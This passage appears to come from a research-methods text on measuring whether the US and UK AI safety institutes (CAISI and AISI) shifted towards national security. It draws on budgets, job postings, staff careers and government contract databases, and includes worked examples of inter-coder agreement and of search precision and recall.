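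People who repeat the $10 million figure tend to leave out that it is a maximum. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations wrote to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee to ask for more money for NIST. They described the $10 million as "allocated" to CAISI (ARI, 2026), although NIST could have given CAISI $6 million and still complied.

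NIST's own figure for CAISI is $11 million rather than $10 million. Inflation does not explain the difference, because NIST's allowance for it adds only 1.7 per cent to the AI line, or about $170,000 on $10 million. NIST also records $56 million for the AI line in 2026, $1 million more than the minimum Congress set. A likelier explanation is that this extra million may have gone to CAISI, but that is only an inference from the two gaps being the same size.

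The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, and covers what CAISI had available to spend that year. It combines the $10 million Congress appropriated with $5 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that lends agencies money to improve their technology. The fund lent CAISI $10 million for 2025 and 2026 together, so IFP counts half in each year. IFP also signed the ARI letter, whose $10 million figure counts only the appropriation, so the two figures do not conflict.

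As IFP notes, the loan predates CAISI's renaming, and its purpose was to develop ways of managing AI risk and to test models for "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. At least some of the security-related testing therefore had funding before the institute changed its name. This is weak evidence that, in the American case, the practice came before the new official language, though a loan's stated purpose is also a justification written for a lender.

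### What Congress might allow and what it has granted

Several bills introduced or drafted in 2026 would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The most advanced is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration requested for 2027. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it after the committee's chairman promised to work on the number later.

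The bill would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI but would not appropriate it, so even if Congress passed the bill unchanged, CAISI might still receive $10 million. The bill does show how its supporters understand the institute, which it would rename the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee records a vote of 29 to 0 in favour. Members added research on how to explain and interpret AI systems, work on standards for AI agents, and assessments of how far AI can carry out AI research by itself. Much of this is broader than national security, so the new name is an incomplete guide to the institute's work. Other drafts place CAISI under different headings. Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* puts it under "frontier artificial intelligence governance", and Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) puts it under standards,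 testing and evaluations.

IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs is a fourth kind of number. IFP costed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given CAISI, and concluded that a minimal version would take $26 million a year and the full version at least $84 million. The gap between $84 million and $10 million shows how far an agency's tasks can exceed its funding. A researcher who relied on the task list alone would greatly overestimate the size of the American government's security programme.

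| Amount | What it is | Source | Does CAISI have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Most that NIST was to use from the 2026 appropriation to expand AI work through CAISI | Federal Budget IQ | Yes, up to that limit |
| $11 million | NIST's base for CAISI | NIST | Apparently |
| $15 million | 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | IFP | Only for 2026 |
| $20 million | Annual authorization in H.R. 9363 | Roll Call | No |
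| $27 million | 2027 request, counted from the inflation-adjusted base | NIST | No |
| $28 million | The same request, apparently counted from the 2026 appropriation | Gates and Szakal | No |
| $84 million | Estimated cost of all CAISI's assigned tasks | IFP | No |
| $100 million | Annual authorization in a withdrawn amendment | House Science Committee | No |

Congress had not set full-year funding for fiscal 2027 by mid-November 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version of the relevant bill in May. Gates and Szakal's slides put NIST's laboratory programmes at $725.4 million in that bill, slightly below the $729.2 million requested, but that total does not show how much the committee proposed for CAISI. Congress then passed a stopgap measure on 1 September to fund the government until 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). The Senate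 Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on 12 November. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described negotiations on funding levels as ongoing.

A stopgap normally holds agencies to the previous year's rate of spending, so CAISI began fiscal 2027 without its increase. Its funding probably fell, since the loan covered only 2025 and 2026. If IFP's account is complete, the money available to CAISI dropped from $15 million to $10 million on 1 October, while a request to more than double its budget was still before Congress. In that case, a study that took the request as evidence of growth would report an increase when funding had fallen.

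### AISI inside its department

AISI has a much larger budget than CAISI, but its spending is harder to trace because it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no separate accounts. Parliament votes on DSIT's totals, and auditors examine those same totals, which are well over £10 billion a year and consist mostly of research funding for universities and laboratories. According to the Associated Press story, CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million, or £60 million. That would be less than 1 per cent of DSIT's spending. If AISI doubled in size or shut down, DSIT's total would change by less than the normal variation in research grants.

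In 2023, the government announced £100 million for the taskforce that preceded the institute. When it launched the permanent institute that November, it promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Ministers made this promise 15 months before they put "security" in the institute's name in February 2025, so continued funding at about that level after the name change would not be a sign of securitization. Unlike a budget line, the promise did not specify how much would go to bias, weapons or anything else.

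Outside estimates of AISI's budget differ. IFP describes its $84 million proposal for CAISI as on a par with peer organizations. It also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same fraction of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. American federal spending is only about four times total British public spending, so $850 million implies a British budget of about $200 million, well over twice the Associated Press figure. The two calculations presumably define the institute's budget, or the government's, differently. Computing power may explain part of the difference, since AISI's launch document promised it priority access to national supercomputers that DSIT pays for separately.

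A researcher would learn little about AISI's purposes from a spending review settlement, even one that named a sum for the institute, because it would be a plan covering several years. Two less prominent documents are more promising. Departments send Parliament a memorandum with each Estimate that explains the main changes since the last one. The Supplementary Estimates, which revise the figures late in the financial year, record transfers of money between departments. If the Home Office or the Ministry of Defence began paying for work at AISI, such a transfer could show it. Such a payment would be stronger evidence of securitization than any rise in AISI's total, because it would mean that a security ministry considered the work worth paying for. The obvious case to check is the criminal misuse team that AISI runs jointly with the Home Office. Finding no transfer for that team would prove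 little, though, since each department might simply pay its own staff.

### Where budgets mislead

American budget records also combine AI bodies with other spending, though less completely than the British records, in which AISI disappears into DSIT. CAISI accounts for about a fifth of NIST's AI line, so the line mostly measures other work. At a higher level, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* introduces AI alongside quantum science and weather research as fields that enhance American competitiveness. The White House science office receives its money through a single account, which Congress does not generally divide by activity, according to a July 2026 briefing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). If that office took over some AI testing, the spending would not appear under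 a separate heading.

When agencies carry unobligated money into the next year, their obligations can grow much faster than their appropriations. For 2025, NIST's AI line had an appropriation of $51.0 million, of which the agency obligated $38.2 million. For 2026, it had $56.0 million and expected to obligate $70.0 million, mostly because it was using up what it had left. Appropriations rose by 10 per cent, while obligations were expected to rise by 83 per cent. A researcher who charted only obligations would see AI spending nearly double in the first full year after CAISI's renaming, and might attribute the increase to its new security tasks. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* counts only new appropriations, so it leaves out the carried-over money that agencies spend. The safest approach is to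 chart both series and average obligations over at least two years.

Other agencies may also pay for an institute's work or do it themselves. IFP suggests that they could buy evaluations from CAISI, which American law allows, or lend it staff without charge. Purchases would appear in CAISI's accounts as income, if at all, and free staff would not appear in its budget. Both arrangements are most likely for security work. IFP expects the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because they have the expertise. Some of the most security-focused work connected with CAISI could therefore cost it nothing.

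Classified budgets hide more, because the US and British governments publish overall totals for their intelligence agencies but almost nothing about individual programmes. If the National Security Agency or its British counterpart, GCHQ, has a team that tests AI models for military or intelligence purposes, outsiders cannot separate its cost from those totals. Secrecy conceals security work far more often than work on bias or consumer protection, which skews research based on public budgets. If officials moved a testing programme from CAISI to an intelligence agency, the public budget would show a fall in spending on AI risk even though the work had become more fully a security matter. A decline in open budgets therefore does not show that security work shrank, although an increase can support a claim that it grew.

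The wording of a budget tends to overstate the role of security. Officials write justifications to persuade the people who control the money, as American agencies did when they recast their work as homeland security after 2001. NIST explains the CAISI increase as a way to secure America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Outside supporters make similar appeals. IFP points out that its $84 million would cost no more than one F-35 fighter, a comparison that makes sense mainly to readers who already see AI as a defence matter.

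NIST's budget request provides a rough test of whether national security language explains funding decisions. The agency's statement of goals describes AI, quantum science and biotechnology together as technologies that will drive American innovation, competitiveness and national security. The administration proposed to raise the AI line by 28 per cent and cut the other two by about a third. All three had the same national security justification, so it cannot explain why the administration proposed an increase only for AI.

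## Job postings, staff numbers and careers

A job posting usually describes work in more detail than a budget line does. An American federal posting lists the duties, required skills, team, grade and pay, any citizenship or security clearance requirements, and the agency's legal authority for the hire. Employers have a reason to be fairly accurate, since a misleading posting attracts the wrong applicants.

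NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* describes a CAISI vacancy, open from 4 to 29 December 2025, for an AI research scientist to test AI systems in workplaces and improve the methods for testing them. The job paid between $120,579 and $195,200 a year. Its formal title was "IT Specialist", which does not indicate that the job involved AI research.

Some of these details are poor indicators of securitization. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* makes US citizenship a condition of every job at the centre, so the rule can't separate security posts from the rest. CAISI's use of "direct-hire authority" is also a poor indicator. This authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and preference for military veterans, which a speech-act scholar might see as a suspension of normal rules, but NIST justifies it by a severe shortage of candidates, not by a threat. NIST used the same sentence to advertise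 for a manager of partnerships with AI companies, and in *Supervisory Management and Program Analyst*, a 2024 posting from before the centre's first renaming.

### A coding scheme for duties

The duties are the most useful part of a posting, but keyword searches sort them badly. A search for "security" would pick up NIST's advert for a research security analyst, who reviews research proposals and foreign partnerships to protect the agency's scientific integrity. A search for "bias" would pick up NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for recruits that refers to "foreign political bias in models", not discrimination.

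It is better for a person to read each duty and give it one code:

| Code | What it covers | Example from CAISI's recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Assessing dangers that AI poses to the public or the state; working with intelligence, military or police bodies | Briefing national security officials on what a model can do in a cyber-attack |
| System protection | Defending AI systems against attack | Testing whether an outsider can hijack an AI agent |
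| General evaluation | Measuring what AI systems can do; building tools for tests | Studying how businesses use AI |
| Standards and partnerships | Writing guidelines; dealing with companies and standards bodies | Managing agreements with AI companies |
| Societal harm | Discrimination, misleading content and similar harms | None in the eight 2026 postings discussed below |
| Support | Administration, training and mentoring | Mentoring new staff and interns |

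The coding scheme separates threats from system protection because "AI security" can mean either. Coders should also not see the posting's date or the institute's name, because someone who expects a shift towards security after a renaming may read one into the postings.

Before coding, the researcher should delete any text that the postings share. CAISI's postings all contain the same paragraphs on drug tests, financial disclosure and trial periods, and the same request for people "passionate about the ideals of our American republic". Commercial job boards also republish federal postings, so a careless researcher can count one vacancy several times.

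### Checking agreement between coders

Two people should code the duties separately, because the borders between the categories are vague. The percentage of duties on which they agree overstates how reliable the scheme is, since two people who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two coders sort 100 duties into "threat" and "other":

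| | Coder B: threat | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: threat | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder A: other | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 duties, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder chose "threat" 40 per cent of the time. By chance, both would choose it for 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the duties, and both would choose "other" for 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

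This counts as "moderate" agreement by a common rule of thumb, but it is probably too low to support a claim about a small change in an institute's work. The coders should discuss the 20 duties they disagreed on, tighten the definitions and try again on postings they haven't seen.

Kappa also falls when one category is rare. If the coders had agreed on five threat duties and 75 others, and disagreed on 20 as before, they would still have agreed 80 per cent of the time, but kappa would be only 0.22. Threat duties may well be rarer in older postings, so a study that compares two periods should publish the counts along with kappa.

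### What CAISI advertised in 2026

In four CAISI job postings from 2026, the number of duties that count as threat work depends heavily on the coding rule. Under a strict rule, a duty counts only if its own wording concerns a threat. Under a broad rule, a duty also counts if it is partly about a threat or serves an evaluation the posting describes as for national security.

| Posting | Duties | Threat duties, strict rule | Threat duties, broad rule | Clearance |
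|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 7 | 7 | 7 | Top secret |
| Biological AI models | 9 | 2 | 9 | None stated |
| Frontier Assessment | 5 | 1 | 2 | None stated |
| Applied Systems | 8 | 0 | 0 | None stated |
| Total | 29 | 10 | 18 | |

Threat work makes up 34 per cent of the duties under the strict rule and 62 per cent under the broad one. Only one coder counted the duties, so there is no kappa to measure agreement between coders. Most of the difference comes from the posting on biological models, in which NIST sought someone to run "national security-related evaluations". Most of the duties it lists, such as choosing benchmarks and estimating uncertainty, would suit any scientist who tests AI. The broad rule seems fairer here, because the person hired would perform all these duties to assess a threat.

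The cyber posting is the clearest evidence of security work. NIST wanted someone with experience of "offensive cyber tradecraft", such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing programs that exploit them. Applicants needed a current top secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence, because the duties "require immediate access to classified intelligence". A new clearance can take more than a year, so the requirement largely limited applicants to people who already worked for security agencies or their contractors. Clearance requirements are usually ambiguous evidence, but NIST tied this one to the work itself. One duty was to provide evidence for the government's "defensive and offensive cyber strategies", which goes beyond assessing the danger from AI and comes close to using AI research as a tool of defence.

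The Frontier Assessment job was more mixed. NIST wanted help tracking threats to national security, competition with other countries, the economic value of AI and the spread of its use. The Applied Systems team's advert for a scientist to study AI in real settings listed no security duties. However, the careers page includes the intelligence community among the audiences for that team's reports, so a posting can omit the security uses of general work.

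Four other postings are easier to code by main purpose than by individual duty, and they fit the same pattern. NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* is about threats. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* is about system protection, despite the word "security" in its title. The postings for the partnerships manager and for a computer scientist to work on technical guidelines at NIST belong under standards. Of the eight postings, three are mainly about threats, one is mixed and four are mainly about something else.

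This describes CAISI's recruitment in 2026 but doesn't show a shift. The 2024 posting for a management job listed promoting "AI safety" to other agencies as a duty. The cyber advert is worded very differently, but it is also for a very different kind of job. A fair baseline would be technical postings from before June 2025.

Wording can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the work. The December 2025 call for recruits and the careers page as updated on 30 September 2026 describe the cyber team's tests in almost identical terms, though elsewhere the page replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". Somebody probably copied the old text and changed the label. The team may have done the same work throughout those nine months, or its work may have changed without anyone rewriting the description.

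A job posting shows only a plan to hire. CAISI may fill a vacancy, leave it empty or, as its adverts allow, hire several people through one advert. None of its six teams was hiring by 30 September 2026, so a lack of new security postings after that date would not mean the centre had lost interest in security. Agencies may also fill the most sensitive posts privately, so public adverts, like public budgets, probably understate security work.

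### How to compare AISI's postings

AISI's postings could be a better test than CAISI's, since the institute and its predecessor had 22 months to recruit before the British renaming. Employers usually take adverts down after the closing date, so researchers have to rely heavily on web archives. These save pages at irregular intervals and may miss a vacancy open for only two weeks. They may also save a page more often as an organization becomes better known, which would create a false impression of growth. Comparing the share of duties related to threats before and after February 2025 is therefore safer than comparing the number of security posts.

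The comparison should match similar jobs, such as research engineers in 2024 and 2026. Posts for the criminal misuse team are especially important. If AISI was already advertising for the same work in 2024, the team's launch was at least partly relabelling. If those duties first appeared afterwards, and postings on societal harms became scarcer, that would be evidence of a real change.

### The 34 posts in the 2027 request

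The increase that NIST requested for CAISI in fiscal 2027 would pay for 34 new posts. NIST lists them by title and grade but doesn't describe their duties. Some titles match recent postings, which suggests what the people would do:

| Title | Posts | Closest posting | Likely code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Research Scientist | 5 | Applied Systems | General evaluation |
| AI Evaluations Scientist | 5 | None | Unclear |
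| Research Engineer/Scientist | 4 | Agent Security | System protection |
| Computer Scientist | 3 | None | Unclear |
| IT Specialist | 3 | Several | Unclear |
| Senior Cyber Offense Specialist | 2 | Cyber | Threat |
| Member of Technical Staff | 2 | Frontier Assessment | Mixed |
| Physical Scientist | 2 | None | Unclear |
| Data Scientist | 2 | None | Unclear |
| AI Standards Architect | 1 | Technical guidelines | Standards and partnerships |
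| Program Manager | 1 | None | Support |
| Management and Program Analyst | 1 | None | Support |
| Administrative and technical support | 3 | None | Support |

Only the two Senior Cyber Offense Specialists have titles that point directly to threat work. They make up 6 per cent of both posts and salaries. The other 94 per cent of the new jobs cannot be assumed to have nothing to do with national security. The biological models posting belongs to the same official job category as "IT Specialist", so a post with that title might involve testing whether AI can help design a pathogen. If all 15 unclear posts and the two mixed ones were threat work, the share would be 56 per cent. It could be higher still, because teams may share titles.

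NIST had already advertised for a Senior Cyber Offense Specialist before any of the 2027 money arrived. The two cyber posts in the request would therefore add people to work that CAISI was already trying to do, and don't prove that it is moving into a new field. As with the money, the new posts would show a turn towards security only if a larger share of them than of the existing jobs involved threat work.

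The same table in the request converts 34 positions into 25 full-time equivalents (FTEs), or person-years of paid work. NIST assumes a "lapse" of 25 per cent, which means it expects the posts to be empty for an average of a quarter of the first year while it recruits. Three-quarters of 34 is 25.5, which NIST rounds down to 25, and the salary cost falls from $4.9 million to $3.7 million. If all 34 people started three months into the year, the accounts would record about 25 FTEs even though 34 people were on staff. In the second year the figure would rise towards 34 without any new posts. NIST also adds four FTEs to its AI line for 2027, even before the increase, because it expects posts filled partway through 2026 to stay filled for all of 2027.

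### Staff numbers and departures

CAISI publishes no headcount, and its staff are hard to separate from NIST's other AI researchers. NIST's AI budget line had 81 positions in 2025 and 93 in 2026, and would have 127 under the budget request. CAISI's $11 million base is about a fifth of the line's 2026 funding, so a proportional share would be about 18 positions. The requested increase comes to about $472,000 per new position, including equipment and contracts. At that rate, $11 million would support about 23 positions.

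Both estimates are rough, since CAISI may spend more or less of its money on computing than NIST's other AI teams do. They also leave out some people who work there. The December 2025 call for recruits also offered arrangements for guest researchers and collaborations with non-profit organizations. Still, the estimates fit ABC News's description of a "tiny" division, and 34 new posts would probably more than double CAISI's staff.

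Positions on the AI line rose by 15 per cent from 2025 to 2026, while NIST as a whole was losing posts. Its main research account went from 2,675 positions to 2,450, a fall of 8 per cent. Many of the lost positions had probably been vacant, because NIST expected the account's FTEs to rise by 3 per cent over the same period, from 2,218 to 2,281. It expected FTEs on the AI line to rise by 22 per cent. AI was clearly a priority, although these numbers can't show whether security was the reason.

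Departures can change an institute's work as much as recruitment does. If an institute has 20 staff, five of whom work on threats, and eight of the others leave, the share working on threats rises from 25 to 42 per cent without the institute hiring any security specialists.

The American centre lost people in 2025, but the records show little about what work they did. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, four months before the first renaming, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The site also mentions layoffs that affected 73 NIST staff. It is very unlikely that all 73 worked at the institute, as one of the site's summaries could suggest, because NIST's whole AI budget line paid for only 67 FTEs in 2025. It is uncertain how many people the institute itself lost, and whether its work on societal harms lost more of them than its work on threats.

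### Careers as evidence

Bigo's work on the shared habits of security professionals gives researchers a reason to look at where staff come from and where they go next. A person who moves from an intelligence agency to an AI institute may bring some of those habits. The effect should be greatest for leaders, who choose priorities and senior staff. A researcher could record each person's previous employers, count how many people came from security bodies, and compare the team with a similar one elsewhere in the department. Professional networking sites are the obvious source, but former intelligence officers often describe their past jobs vaguely, so the count would probably be too low.

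AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) described joining "only a few months ago", which was after AISI was renamed in February. The timing fits the idea that official speech changed first and practice followed, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the government wanted an experienced manager of technical staff who was used to working with secrets.

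Beaumont's account of the year suggests that the institute had moved closer to security bodies without giving up its other subjects. Beaumont mentions exercises and briefings with national security partners and says that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit". That is hard to reconcile with Kyle's assurance that the work would not change. But Beaumont also highlights a study of how AI persuades people, with more than 76,000 participants, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind that covers AI's effects on the economy. Much of this work must have begun before Beaumont arrived, so the institute's programme in 2026 and 2027 would be a better test of what a director from GCHQ changes.

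CAISI's choice of leader in April 2026 is harder to interpret. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Department of Commerce had picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, but chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. According to 张, in *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, he had also been acting head of the government's advanced energy research agency and had worked at the Office of Naval Research. The naval job links Fall to defence, but he has spent most of his career managing science.

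The department replaced Burns, an AI researcher from industry, with a science administrator who had some defence experience. 张, citing the *Washington Post*, attributed Burns's removal to his time at Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. Mitchell traced the conflict to the company's refusal to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, after which the defence secretary called Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security". A dispute over the military use of AI thus seems to have led to Burns's removal. There is no sign that the department was looking for someone with a security background, so his successor's defence experience may not be evidence of securitization.

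News reports disagree on whether Burns ever ran CAISI. ABC News wrote that the department hired and then fired its director within days, whereas Mitchell described a change of plan before Burns had fully joined. Mitchell's article carries a correction because an earlier version said Burns would leave CAISI. A dated personnel record would settle the question, and researchers could file a freedom-of-information request for one.

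Chris Fall's tenure as CAISI director was too short to reveal much. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported in July that he had resigned after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre for the time being. Raman was still running it in November. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), which relays an October report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If the centre has about 20 staff, these three make up a large part of its experienced leadership, but the report does not name them, so nobody outside government can yet trace their careers.

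## Contract and grant databases

An institute that cannot hire a specialist can pay an outside organization to do the work, so its contracts also show what it wants done. A contract notice usually gives the buyer, supplier, dates, value and a short description of the task. Unlike a job posting, which describes only a plan, an award notice records an agreed deal.

The hard part is finding the relevant notices, because governments buy a great deal of AI for their own use, and most of these purchases have no bearing on whether those governments have come to see AI as a threat.

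### Where to look

| Database | What it holds | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| USAspending | US federal contracts, grants and loans, with the money obligated | Defense Department contracts appear about 90 days late |
| SAM.gov | US invitations to bid, often with a full description of the work | An invitation may never lead to a contract |
| Contracts Finder | Smaller UK contracts, and purchases that began under older rules | Notices can appear long after the award |
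| Find a Tender | Larger UK contracts, and most new UK purchases since 24 February 2025 | One contract can produce several notices |
| Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) | Public contracts in the EU above certain values | EU research grants are in a separate database, CORDIS |

The British rules on where to publish contract notices changed when the Procurement Act 2023 took effect on 24 February 2025, ten days after the government renamed AISI. A researcher who searched only Find a Tender could therefore see more small AISI contracts after the renaming than before, even if AISI's purchasing had not changed. Any study of British contracts needs to search both Find a Tender and Contracts Finder.

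### Building the dataset

Each row of the dataset should represent one contract. The databases publish notices, and a single contract may produce several, so a researcher who counts notices will count some contracts more than once.

The search should cover every name the institute has had, the names of its known suppliers, and terms for the work itself, such as "frontier AI", "red teaming" and "dangerous capabilities". It has to cover descriptions as well as titles, because a title search for "AISI" would miss some of the institute's notices. One, for participants in experiments on how AI affects people, is titled "5000000" (DSIT, 2025), presumably because someone entered a value in the wrong field. Another, for a review of AISI's methods of assessing risk, is titled "Justification" (DSIT, 2025).

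The buyer field is also unreliable. Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, a commercial site's copy of an official notice, lists the energy department as the buyer of chemistry and biology tests for AISI. The energy department and DSIT share a purchasing team.

Broad search terms bring in contracts that have nothing to do with AI. In the first of three studies of US federal AI contracts, the think tank Brookings found that AI Solutions had the most contracts, with 56 from NASA and 10 from the Department of Defense, followed by AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. The search may have picked up some of these contracts only because the suppliers have "AI" in their names.

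The next step is to remove duplicates. DSIT (2026) published three notices for one short contract with Avella Security, all with the same procurement identifier, so keeping one row per identifier removes the extras. That may not be enough when a contract appears in two databases. A contract for human experts to attack AI models' safeguards first appeared on Contracts Finder (2024), then on Find a Tender as DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*, after a change took its value over Find a Tender's threshold. Some duplicates also list different values. DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024) has an upper value of £900,000, while a near-identical notice that DSIT published on the same day has one of £600,000. The supplier and dates match, so comparing those fields would reveal the duplicate.

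The researcher should also sort contracts by start date rather than publication date. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published a notice for a £2.3 million AISI contract that ran from October 2024 to March 2025. A researcher who sorted by publication date would count this purchase, made before AISI was renamed, as evidence of what it did afterwards.

A person then reads each description and codes its purpose. The codes for job duties also work for contracts, with one added for AI that the government buys for its own use, in defence or elsewhere. Titles can be misleading. DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* seems to concern weaknesses in the institute's own computers, so it would be coded as a running cost. Stotles' *AI Cyber Security Standards* records that DSIT paid Accenture £84,500 for help with standards, which belongs under the protection of AI systems.

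The researcher records the buyer and supplier for each contract and traces subsidiaries to their parent companies. Otherwise, a defence group that wins ten contracts through ten subsidiaries will look like ten small firms.

### How a keyword search over- and undercounts

Precision and recall measure how well a search works. Precision is the share of results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant notices that the search finds. Measuring either one requires someone to read a sample of notices by hand.

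Suppose a department published 1,000 notices, of which 50 were for AI risk work. A search for "AI" and "security" returns 80 notices, of which 30 are for AI risk work. The other 50 results are for things like software that uses AI to filter out malware.

Precision = relevant notices found / all notices found = 30 / 80 = 37.5 per cent

Recall = relevant notices found / all relevant notices = 30 / 50 = 60 per cent

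The search returns 80 notices when only 50 are relevant, and it misses 20 of those 50. A plausible total doesn't show that a search works, because a search that returned 50 notices, including the same 30 relevant ones, would have the correct total even though two-fifths of its results were wrong.

Precision is easy to estimate, because the researcher only has to read some of the results. To estimate recall, the researcher has to read notices that the search did not return. Suppose someone reads a random 92 of the 920 remaining notices and finds two that concern AI risk. Scaling up by ten gives 20 missed notices and a recall of 60 per cent. But because this estimate rests on only two notices, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2 to about 70 missed notices, so recall could be anywhere from 30 to 94 per cent. It is better to read every notice from the most likely buyers and sample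 only the rest.

Changes in recall, the share of relevant contracts that a search finds, are the worst problem for a study of change over time. Suppose a department awards 50 relevant contracts every year, and officials start using the word "security" in more of their descriptions, which raises recall from 60 to 90 per cent. The search finds 30 contracts in the first year and 45 in the second, so contracting appears to grow by 50 per cent even though the department bought the same things. Renaming an institute can also change recall, as can an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

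### Ceilings and obligations in American AI contracts

In the second Brookings study, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) show how much the results depend on which dollar figure a researcher uses. They searched contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI" and compared 472 contracts from the first study with 489 new ones. The contracts' potential value rose from $355 million to $4.56 billion, and the Department of Defense's share of it rose from 76 to 95 per cent.

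Potential value is the contract ceiling, the most the government may spend if it uses every option and places every order. Obligations, the money it had legally committed, rose much less, from $261 million to $675 million. Larson and colleagues found that 226 of the new contracts had ceilings of $15 million each and 25 had ceilings of $30 million each, and that the government had obligated nothing on any of them. These ceilings total $4.14 billion, or 91 per cent of total potential value. Without them, potential value would have risen only to about $420 million. Larson and colleagues suggest that officials set the ceilings at the largest amount they had authority to sign for, so that they could add money later.

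The defence share also rose when measured by obligations, but by about half as much as when measured by ceilings. According to TIME, the Defense Department's obligations in the same data rose from $190 million to $557 million, or from 73 to 83 per cent of all obligations.

The latest study, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), found an even wider gap between ceilings and obligations. It identified 1,743 new contracts between September 2023 and March 2026, with $7.2 billion obligated out of a potential $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 76 per cent of the contracts and almost 99 per cent of the potential value.

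Obligations in the latest batch were more than ten times those in the 2024 study, but it also covers a longer period. Monthly obligations grew about sevenfold if the earlier contracts cover the 20 months up to September 2023, as Denford and colleagues say, or about fourfold if they cover a single year, as Larson and colleagues said.

A few large awards can also create a trend. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, by the market-research firm Deltek, counts $5.6 billion in AI obligations over three years, 72 per cent of it for defence. Spending peaked in 2023, which Deltek attributes to extra orders under certain existing contracts, particularly two large defence programmes. A researcher should therefore repeat any calculation without the largest few awards, and report the number of contracts along with their value. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google,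 OpenAI and xAI, described by the contracting consultancy USFCR, would add only four to a count of contracts but could add a great deal to a total based on contract ceilings.

Estimates of the growth in defence AI contracts around 2023 differ widely. Fortune (2024) counted about $670 million in the two years after the release of ChatGPT, 20 per cent more than in 2021 and 2022. In Larson and colleagues' data, the potential value of defence contracts grew by about 1,500 per cent. The two analyses cover different periods and may have used different search terms, so both could be right, but neither figure is very informative without its method.

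All these studies mainly measure AI bought for security purposes, not work on AI as a threat. A navy that buys software to predict engine failures is using AI as a tool, and the purchase doesn't show how its officers view AI risk. Larson and colleagues expect defence priorities to become dominant in the government's overall use of AI. If that happened, military buying might eventually affect how officials see AI risk, but contract totals could not show that effect.

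### Counts from Stanford and Georgetown

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers a longer period and more countries. It estimates public spending on AI between 2013 and 2024 at about $20.4 billion in America and about $3.7 billion in Europe, including $1.6 billion in Britain. The American figure includes grants, while the European one covers only contracts, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks. Britain committed $454 million in 2024 alone, 28 per cent of its total for the period. These figures measure public demand for AI in general, including AI for hospitals and tax offices as well as armies, so they are a poor guide to securitization in either sense.

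McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) describe the best-documented method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. To find candidates, they searched with a list of Chinese keywords. They then classified each notice twice, once by applying longer keyword lists to its title and once with a language model given a written definition of "AI-related". If both classifications agreed, they accepted the result. Otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

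The second check was necessary because the longer list includes general words such as "software", "server" and "data". But the keywords and the model could make the same mistake without anyone noticing, so a hand-checked sample should include cases where they agreed. The definition is also broad, since it covers any notice that "may involve" AI-enabled systems.

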